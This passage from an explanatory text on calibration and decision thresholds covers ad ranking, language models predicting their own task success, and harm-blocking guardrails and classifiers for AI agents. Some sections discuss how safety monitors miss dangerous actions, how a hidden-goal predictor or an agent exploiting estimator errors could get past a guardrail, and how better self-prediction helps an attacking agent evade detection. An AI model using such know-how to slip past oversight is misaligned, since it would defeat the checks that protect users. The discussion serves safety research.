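Spotify instead corrects its scores after training. *An Audio-centric Multi-task Learning Framework for Streaming Ads Targeting on Spotify* (2025) warns that miscalibration can put ads in the wrong order, lose revenue and distort prices. Spotify's engineers use temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each kind of prediction, and found that it calibrated about as well as more complex methods. When the only outcomes are click and no click, temperature scaling never changes the order of the probabilities but changes their ratios. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 3% and 1% become 15% and 9%, so the second ad above would win.

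### Calibration after a filter

If you choose the cases a model scores highest, its predictions for them can be too optimistic even if each prediction is right on average. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2023) calls this maximization bias. Suppose 100 ads all have a true click probability of 5%, but random errors make the model estimate 4% for half of them and 6% for the other half. If a site shows the 50 ads with the highest estimates, the predicted click rate is 6% but the true rate is 5%.

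These estimates are unbiased for each ad, but they aren't calibrated, because ads with a stated probability of 6% get clicks 5% of the time. If they were calibrated, choosing ads by score alone would keep them calibrated. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lost in the Funnel* that calibration can break when a filter uses other information that helps predict the outcome. Suppose 100 ads score 0.8 for relevance to a search, and 80 of them are relevant. A filter that also uses other features keeps 20 of the relevant ads and 10 of the irrelevant ones. Only 67% of the remaining ads are relevant, but their score is still 0.8.

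More generally, let Y be 1 if the ad is relevant, R = Y − s the error in its score, and A = 1 if the ad passes the filter. Among ads with the same score,

E[R | A = 1] = E[R] + Cov(R, A) / Pr(A = 1).

In the example, the covariance is −0.04 and the probability of passing is 0.3, so the average error moves from 0 to −0.13.

Somani and colleagues found this problem in Microsoft's search advertising. Before filtering, the relevance scores had an ECE of 1.6% and 1.9% in two regions, but among the ads that reached the auction it was 7.8% and 8.1%. Nearly all of the increase came from selection among ads with similar scores. The engineers fitted isotonic regression to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filters, then tested the corrected scores on live searches for 20 days. ECE at the auction fell to 3.1% and 2.3%. The site showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, users clicked on a larger share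 of them, and revenue didn't change significantly.

The paper attributes the drop mainly to irrelevant ads that had passed a fixed quality threshold because their scores were too high. A higher threshold on the old scores would have removed nearly the same ads, since isotonic regression doesn't reverse their order. The test didn't include this simpler remedy, so it doesn't show how much the auction itself gained from better probabilities.

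### Nine contracts worth a dollar each

An AI agent that chooses its own tasks has to predict before it starts whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this ability in three experiments.

In the first experiment, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. The models weren't allowed hidden reasoning, because they might have used it to solve the task before giving a prediction. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

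The second experiment turned these predictions into decisions. Each model received nine contracts in a row. It could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for an incorrect one. It stated its probability of success and its decision together, and after each attempt it learned the result. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and arranged them in every possible pattern of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. There are 2⁹ = 512 such patterns, so each model went through 512 runs. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later.)

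Half of the contracts were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything earned nothing on average. Perfect predictions would have earned $0.50 per contract. In general,

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted).

Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious over the nine contracts, but its AUROC didn't rise, so it got no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its predictions stayed just as optimistic and its profit stayed near zero. Several other models, notably the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, also earned much more by the ninth contract, while their AUROC rose only slightly. Barkan and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts.

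Moving the cut-off alone can have this effect. Suppose a model's scores for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and its AUROC is 0.71. With a cut-off that accepts 90% of the unsolvable tasks, it accepts 98% of the solvable ones and earns $0.04 per contract. With a stricter cut-off, it accepts 35% of the unsolvable tasks and 65% of the solvable ones and earns $0.15, although the ranking is the same. No other cut-off would earn this model more, so getting closer to $0.50 would require a better ranking.

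Overconfidence mattered here because the number of contracts to accept wasn't fixed. If the models had seen all nine contracts at once and had to accept exactly four, predictions that were uniformly too high would have led to the same choices as calibrated ones.

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions matched their stated probabilities. Nearly all the decisions fitted a rule of accepting when the stated probability was above a threshold, which could vary with the money earned so far. The thresholds implied that every model was averse to risk. For example, a model that accepts only above 0.8 acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good.

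The models may have been correcting for overconfidence rather than showing a dislike of losses. A model whose stated probabilities are too high should use a threshold above 0.5 even if its only goal is to maximise profit, and the prompt described past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The match between decisions and probabilities is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models wrote both in the same reply. Every contract had the same stakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have adjusted to larger penalties.

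Better predictions of success could also make an agent more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed action can lead to detection. An agent that can predict which actions will fail can avoid them.

### Confidence during longer tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. After each tool call, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence also grew on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better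 at telling success from failure after finishing than after the first step. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a separate agent, built on the same model, judge the work on 100 harder software tasks. When reviewing finished solutions, the Gemini 3 Pro agent predicted 77% success, but the true rate was 22%. The GPT-5.2-Codex agent predicted 73% against a true rate of 35%, and the Claude Opus 4.5 agent predicted 61% against 27%. AUROC for these reviews was between 0.51 and 0.58. Agents that judged the tasks before any work began had slightly higher values, from 0.53 to 0.64, despite having less information. The differences were within the margin of error, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewer from the task's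 difficulty.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, which only corrects the scale of the predictions, reduced it to 0.01. But recalibration couldn't improve this agent's AUROC of 0.58, so most of its corrected predictions were probably close to the average success rate of 35%. With the one-dollar contracts, where the threshold is 0.5, an agent with such predictions would avoid losses by declining nearly everything, but it would still be poor at finding the tasks it could do.

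Overconfidence persists in newer models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to predict their success on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 is a large model, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal device. The models saw only the description of each task. The table shows each model's success rate on two benchmarks and how many percentage points higher its average prediction was.

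| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

These errors would matter if a company assigned each task to the model with the highest stated chance of success. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B predicted success about 80% of the time and Tmax-9B about 77%, but Tmax-9B succeeded more often. As in the choice between the agent and a clerk, the two models' predictions need to be on the same scale.

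The models' Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B, where lower is better. Predicting each model's own average success rate for every task would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, respectively. All three models' predictions were less accurate than this constant baseline, though recalibration might still make them useful if they rank the tasks well.

### Plans with many steps

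Small errors grow when an agent multiplies the probabilities of many steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the plan needs all of them, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose a plan has 30 steps, and the agent gives each a 0.99 probability of success when the true probability is 0.97. The agent expects the plan to succeed with probability 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74, but the true probability is 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40, so an error of 2 percentage points per step becomes an error of 34 points for the whole plan.

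Multiplying every step's probability by the same number can also change which plan looks best. Suppose the alternative to the 30-step plan has five steps that each succeed with probability 0.85. The whole five-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.44, which is slightly better than the 30-step plan. If the agent overstates every step's probability by about 2%, the five-step plan appears to succeed with probability 0.49 and the 30-step plan with probability 0.74. The error is multiplied in five times for one plan and 30 times for the other, so it doesn't cancel as it would in a comparison of two single tasks.

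Multiplying even calibrated step scores can give the wrong probability of success if the steps depend on each other, as in the coin-toss example in the first section. Suppose steps succeed 99.9% of the time on easy tasks and 94.1% of the time on hard ones, and the agent can't tell these tasks apart. If the two kinds are equally common, a score of 0.97 for every step is calibrated. But 97% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones succeed after 30 steps, for an average of 57%, well above the 40% that multiplication gives. Multiplication also underestimates success if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repaired half of them, the original 30-step plan would succeed 64% of the time.

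It is therefore safer to predict the success of the whole task directly and check those predictions against finished tasks. With 100 finished tasks, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 40% is easy to tell from 74%. Telling 97% from 99% for a single step takes far more data.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to output at each step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is highest on average when c is the true probability of success. After training on recorded attempts in three simulated environments, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

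In two of the three environments, the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence. After Hathidara removed their influence, the confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, so the training had taught the model something beyond those two signals. In the shopping environment, a reward that used only the order of the confidence scores produced an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.864 for the reward above. The difference was well within the margin of error, so training for true probabilities had no clear advantage for ranking.

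In a further experiment, the model trained on its own live attempts at simulated household tasks, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, its confidence at the first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail, but its confidence was less reliable for telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to accept than for deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again.

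## Escalating rare and serious harms

Some harms are so costly that an agent should hand over a case even when harm is very unlikely. Suppose the shop also lets its refund agent run commands on the customer database, where a bad command could expose every customer's card details. An engineer's review of a command costs 1 unit, an exposure costs 1,000, and the engineer always spots a bad command. If a command is harmful with probability p, running it unreviewed has an expected cost of 1,000p, so the agent should escalate when

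p > 1/1,000 = 0.001.

If the reviewer catches a harmful command with probability r, a command is worth reviewing when its probability of harm exceeds c / (r × L), where c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a missed harm. If an engineer catches half of the harmful commands instead of all of them, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.002, because each review prevents half as much harm on average.

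Now suppose a command has a true probability of 0.002 but a score of 0.0005. The agent runs it, with an expected loss of 2 units, when a review would have used only 1, so the error loses 1 unit on average. A score that is too high does less damage, because a needless review never wastes more than 1 unit. But running a command with a true probability of 0.05 and a score of 0.0005 loses 49 units more, on average, than reviewing it.

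### Why ECE misses these errors

The table compares two agents that each run 100,000 commands. Every command that it leaves out has a correct score.

| | Commands with a wrong score | True probability | Score | ECE | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2,000 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 | 2,000 units |
| Agent B | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0 |

Agent B's ECE is 200 times as high, but its errors are harmless because it would escalate those commands even if its scores were accurate. At a threshold of 0.001, an underestimate of only a thousandth or two can matter, so nearly all of a typical ECE comes from scores far from the threshold. Binning makes this worse because, with ten equal bins, every score below 0.1 falls into the same bin, where errors on either side of the threshold can cancel.

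### Checking a very small probability

To find out whether a score of 0.0005 is right, someone has to grade commands with about that score, and almost none of them will be harmful. *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, gives a rule for this situation, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons. If none of n patients has the event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 3/n. The rule comes from finding the rate at which n clean cases in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

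(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995, so the shop needs about 3,000 commands without a single harm. Their scores must be near the threshold, because even a million harmless lookups would provide no evidence about the doubtful commands.

Even a safe group of commands will often fail this test. If the true rate is 0.0005, half the threshold, there is a 78% chance of at least one harm among 3,000 commands. If one harm occurs, the shop needs about 4,700 commands to reach the same conclusion. Large errors are easier to find. If the true rate is 0.002, the 3,000 commands will contain six harms on average, compared with 1.5 if the score of 0.0005 is right.

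With fewer cases, using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the probability can lead to poor decisions, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose one kind of command has run 300 times without harm, and another has caused 50 harms in 10,000 runs. The upper bounds are 0.01 and about 0.006, so an engineer who relies on them would review the first kind before the second, though the first may well be safer.

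Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate that uses other knowledge, such as the record of similar commands. Without such knowledge, the estimate can depend on an arbitrary choice of prior. After 700 clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an estimate of 1/702, or 0.0014, while the Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives 0.5/701, or 0.0007. The agent would escalate under the first prior but not the second.

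### A daily quota or an alarm for each case

The shop could have an engineer review the 50 most worrying commands each day. The agent should rank commands by expected harm, as with the clerk who checks requests of different value. This requires only that the ratios between the probabilities be correct. A command with a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 data leak (an expected loss of $50) should come before one with a 2% chance of sending a duplicate $60 refund (an expected loss of $1.20).

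A quota of 50 reviews a day fixes the engineer's workload but doesn't limit the risk from commands that go unreviewed. If 80 commands are above the threshold one day, 30 of them run without review. When only five are, the engineer reviews 45 commands that aren't worth reviewing. The agent also has to hold its commands until it can compare them, which is impractical if customers are waiting.

The alternative is a rule that blocks or alerts case by case. If the rule compares each score with 0.001, scores around 0.001 must be accurate. The shop can avoid this requirement by choosing a cut-off that gives a false-alarm rate it can tolerate. It takes 10,000 ordinary commands, nearly all of them harmless, and sets the cut-off so that 100 of them would raise an alarm. This requires almost no examples of harm, which is useful when harm is rare.

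Such a cut-off limits how often the agent interrupts harmless work, as long as future commands resemble past ones. It doesn't ensure that the agent catches any particular share of harmful commands, or that an alarm is worth the interruption. The number of reviews also grows with the number of commands.

Calibrated probabilities make each alarm worth raising on average, but they don't limit the total harm. If the agent runs a million commands that each have a 0.0005 probability of causing an exposure, the shop should expect 500 exposures, even though running each command was the right decision at the stated costs. If the shop can't tolerate 500 exposures, it has set the loss from each one too low.

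For some actions, it is better not to use a score. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that safeguards built on language models make an agent less likely to break a given requirement but can't guarantee that it never will. The paper favours symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces, such as a ban on exporting the card table. These rules need no probabilities, but they cover only the dangers that someone has thought to write down.

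### Net benefit and decision curves in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of what poor calibration costs when the threshold is low. Doctors often use a measure called net benefit, which counts the patients that a model rightly selects for treatment or further tests and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among N patients, and t is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the penalty for a false positive is a quarter of the gain from a true positive, which suits a doctor who would do at most five biopsies to find one cancer. At a threshold of 0.1%, the penalty is 1/999 of the gain.

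A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always scores zero, and treating everyone scores above zero only when the threshold is below the event rate, the share of patients who have the condition. At thresholds where the model falls below either line, using it is worse than having no model.

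Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients per setting to find out when miscalibration has this effect. The settings had event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They then distorted the true risks on the log-odds scale by adding a constant or by stretching or shrinking the scale, which left the AUROC unchanged.

| Distortion | When the model could be worse than no model |
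|---|---|
| Risks too low | At thresholds below the event rate, where treating everyone was better |
| Risks too high | At thresholds above the event rate, where treating no one was better |
| Risks too extreme | In both ranges |
| Risks not extreme enough | Never |

Miscalibration lowered net benefit in every case, though it did less damage when the AUROC was high or the threshold was close to the event rate. In one setting, with an event rate of 20%, an AUROC of 0.76 and a threshold of 10%, the calibrated model has a net benefit of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for treating everyone. If the model instead gives a true risk of 10% as 4%, and shifts all other risks by the same amount in log-odds, its net benefit falls to 0.103, so the doctor would do better to treat everyone.

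For the shop, whether scores that are too low or too high can be worse than no model depends on how common harmful commands are. If 1 in 200 is harmful, the rate is above the threshold of 0.001, and an engineer without a model should review everything. Scores that are too low can then be worse than no model. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, an engineer without a model should review nothing. Scores that are too low will still miss harms, but the few commands they flag are worth reviewing. Scores that are too high can be worse than no model in this case, because they cause thousands of needless reviews.

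Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which does no good if the nodes contain only benign tissue. A model fitted on 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue gave probabilities that were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common. It did worse than treating everyone as benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and worse than treating no one as benign between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed both failures, but the researchers tested the correction on the same patients they used to fit it, which overstates its benefit. They also cite a version of the Framingham heart-disease score that overestimated risk in a group of British patients, fewer than 9% of whom developed the disease. Using that score did harm at thresholds of about 20% and above.

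As with regret, a decision made at a single threshold needs the calibration curve to be correct at only one point. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves this for net benefit, as long as the event rate rises with the score. Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2015), in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models*, add that a model calibrated over the whole range never does worse than using no model.

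A model can therefore look poorly calibrated overall and still serve its purpose. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* describes a model with a calibration slope of 1.36 and an intercept of 1.08, where perfect calibration would give 1 and 0. Its designers judged one true alarm to be worth about 11 false ones, which implies a threshold of 8.3%. If the slope and intercept have their usual meaning, a prediction of 8.3% corresponds to a true risk of about 10%. The miscalibration would then lead to the wrong action only for patients with predictions between 7.1% and 8.3%.

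### Blocking an action by its probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several collaborators want a case-by-case rule of this kind for powerful AI agents. A separate system would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that testing an AI before release is useful but not enough. One reason is that, by the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a harm rate just under 1 in 1,000.

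The estimating system doesn't know exactly how the world works, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, have it consider many theories. Each theory has a posterior probability, which depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the data. Suppose three theories remain for a database command:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
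|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The weighted average is 0.00067, so a rule with a threshold of 0.001 would allow the command. But if the third theory is true, the probability is 0.01. The paper compares this to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which, and that member may be outvoted. A cautious system would use the credible theory that gives the highest probability of harm.

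The paper offers two ways to pick that member. One multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it gives and uses the theory with the largest product. Theory 3 has the largest product here, so the system blocks the command. With enough independent observations from the same source, the true probability of harm is no higher than the selected theory's estimate.

The other works when the observations aren't independent, as when an agent's own actions affect what it sees. It ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The system then uses the highest probability of harm among the remaining theories. With α = 0.1, theory 3 drops out and the command runs, but with α = 0.05, theory 3 stays and the system blocks the command.

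This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. If that initial probability was 1 in 1,000 and the shop wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with about 1/20,000 of the posterior could then block an action.

The weighted-average rule needs calibrated estimates near the threshold, because the average has to fall on the right side of it. The two cautious rules only need estimates that are not too low, but they also block harmless actions. They still depend on the true theory being on the list and on the system being able to compute the posteriors.

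Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a fixed limit. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near 0, which kept both explosions and reward low, and rejected little when α was near 1, which made explosions frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the plain average, so the cautious bound had no clear advantage. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns compounds to a 93% risk over the game. The threshold therefore has to account for how many actions the agent will take, even when the probabilities are calibrated.

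Later papers develop the idea into a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the system reject an action if the estimated risk of violating any plausible reading of the safety rules is above a threshold. The paper also proposes rejecting questions whose premise is almost certainly false, because the answers could be meaningless.

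In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that withholds an output when acting raises the log-odds of harm, compared with doing nothing, by more than a set amount. For rare harms, this depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities, so an error that halves both would have almost no effect on the decision. But the rule can block a small increase in the probability of harm while allowing a much larger one. With a limit of 0.5, it would block an action that raises the probability from 0.00001 to 0.00002, a change of 0.69 in log-odds, and allow one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.27, a change of 0.39.

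The 2026 paper argues that if training never rewards the effects of a prediction, it is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions, as one with hidden goals might. This safety argument does not cover unintended errors from too little data or computing power. That is a large gap for rare harms, because a single error, such as estimating a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.002, is enough to let a dangerous action through, and there is little data to correct it.

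*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a separate filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system, and that if the filter were equally capable, nobody would need the untrusted system. Bengio's group can accept the second point because their 2026 design builds agents from the predictor itself, with ordinary code around it supplying whatever initiative a task requires. The first point means that perfect filtering can't be promised, but a filter that stops most harms can still have a large net benefit.

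The 2024 paper itself raises other objections. Very cautious theories may block too much, so the paper suggests learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If no theory on the list is true, some of the results still hold for the theories that fit the data best, but a good fit to ordinary data doesn't ensure a good estimate of rare harm. The paper leaves open how to correct for errors in the neural network that would estimate the probabilities, and how to keep an agent from learning to exploit those errors.

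### Escalation in deployed systems

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses an alarm without explicit probabilities. It originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most of these requests. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For riskier actions, a fast filter answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower check with written reasoning then reviews the actions it flags.

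On 10,000 real actions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose missing a dangerous action is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a safe one. Out of a million actions, the second stage prevents about 81,000 needless blocks. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, it also misses about 10 more dangerous actions than the fast filter alone. That is as bad as 10,000 needless blocks, so the second stage is well worth having. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it misses about 104 more, which is as bad as 104,000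 needless blocks, so the fast filter alone would be better. The two options are equally good when about 1 in 1,300 actions is dangerous.

A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do its task, so a false alarm usually causes just one retry. The system escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the risk but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. Moving the cut-off to catch these misses would add false alarms.

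In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and the testers weren't working on their own code.

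These catch rates change the threshold for involving a person. If the loss from a danger is 1,000 times the burden of a review, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangers is worth consulting only when the probability of danger is above 0.0074, and one who catches 5% only when it is above 0.02. People may well pay more attention to a rare alarm than to the fiftieth routine request, so a system that rarely escalates could justify a lower threshold. For data theft, the classifier has rules that it should never override, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

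According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations that may involve violence, and trained reviewers read them in context. The reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 200 such referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026.

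A police report can do more harm to an innocent user than a ban, so it has a higher threshold, and some users will be banned but not reported. Jeong Ho-seon's Korean column for iNews24 (2026) describes one such case. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over activity related to gun violence but didn't tell the police, because it judged that the conversations didn't meet its standard for a referral. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province is suing the company for failing to warn the police.

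The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable. A single missed case is hard to interpret as evidence about the threshold, because any threshold above zero will miss some cases. One would need to know how many banned users looked equally dangerous and how many of them went on to hurt someone. OpenAI's description of its process includes neither of these numbers nor a false alarm rate, though the company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

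## When base rates or inputs change after deployment

Recalibrated scores and fitted cut-offs depend on new cases resembling the graded ones. After deployment, the outcome can become rarer or more common, the mix of incoming cases can change, or the relationship between the inputs and the outcome can change. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the usual names for these changes: prior probability shift, covariate shift and concept shift.

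All three can happen to the refund agent. If a fraud ring moves on to other shops, the share of fraudulent requests might fall from 10% to 1%. A sale might bring in many new accounts. Or fraudsters might start using AI to generate photographs of broken kettles, which would make photographs weaker evidence.

| What changes | Order of the scores | Fitted cut-off | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Stays right | Must move to match the same decision threshold | Lost, but multiplying the odds by one number restores it |
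| Only the mix of inputs | Can go wrong if different kinds of case share a score | Can go wrong for the same reason | Can go wrong for the same reason |
| What the inputs mean | Can go wrong | Can go wrong | Can go wrong, and repairing it takes new labels |

### A change in the base rate

Let π be the old share of fraudulent requests and x what the model knows about a request. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud are

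p / (1 − p) = [Pr(x | fraud) / Pr(x | honest)] × [π / (1 − π)].

If fraudulent requests still look like earlier frauds and honest ones like earlier honest ones, the first factor is unchanged for every request. A new base rate π′ therefore multiplies all the odds by the same number,

k = [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

and the corrected probability is

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

When fraud falls from 10% to 1%, its odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so k = 1/11. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/11, so the corrected probability is 1/12, or about 0.08. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.45, and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.01.

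Since p′ always rises with p, the order and the AUROC stay the same. A fraud team that checks the 50 highest-scoring requests a day will still check the right ones, though fewer of them will be frauds. The ratios between probabilities do change, though only slightly when the probabilities are small. A score of 0.9 used to mean 1.8 times the risk of a score of 0.5 and now means 5.4 times the risk, so a rule that multiplies scores by amounts of money can give wrong results.

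If a fraud check is worthwhile at a probability of 0.1, the cut-off on the old scores has to rise from 0.1 to 0.55. Leaving it at 0.1 wastes the team's time. A rise in fraud is more dangerous. If the rate goes from 1% to 10%, an old score of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.1, and an agent that keeps its old cut-off lets those requests through unchecked.

When fraud becomes rarer, a cut-off chosen to give a certain false-alarm rate still gives that rate, because honest requests score as they did before. But a smaller share of the flagged requests are fraudulent. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of frauds and 5% of honest requests. If the proportion of requests that are fraudulent falls from 10% to 1%, the proportion of flagged requests that are fraudulent falls from 64% to 14%.

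This mismatch can exist from the first day. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the example of case-control studies in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The data in these studies don't contain the classes in their real-world proportions. Elkan also proved a formula for adjusting the share of negative examples in the training data to suit a given decision. Here, multiplying the number of honest examples by 11 would have the same effect as dividing the odds by 11.

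### Finding the new base rate without labels

The correction needs the new base rate, which the shop can estimate from unlabelled requests. The simplest method uses the share of requests that the model flags. With the rates above, a fraud share of π′ leads to a flagged share of 0.80π′ + 0.05(1 − π′). If the model now flags 5.75% of requests, then

π′ = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01.

Saerens and his co-authors instead use expectation maximization (EM), which works with the full range of scores. EM takes the old base rate as its first estimate, corrects every new score for the current estimate, uses the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", with calibrated probabilities of 0.64 and 0.023, the first two rounds give estimates of 5.8% and 4.1%, and later rounds approach 1%. *The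 Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) notes that EM did better than the flag-counting method in the original experiments.

EM needs calibrated scores. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), it is sure to find the true base rate only if the classifier was fully calibrated on the old data and is reasonably accurate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) shows that if the scores are biased, for example averaging 12% on data with a base rate of 10%, EM can estimate a change in the base rate when there was none. In the paper's experiments, EM performed poorly with such scores and sometimes made the results worse.

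Both methods also assume that only the base rate has changed, and unlabelled data can't fully confirm this. If honest customers started sending blurrier photographs and the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 5.75%, the model would flag 5.75% of requests even if there were no fraud, and the shop would estimate a fraud rate of 1%.

### A new mix of cases

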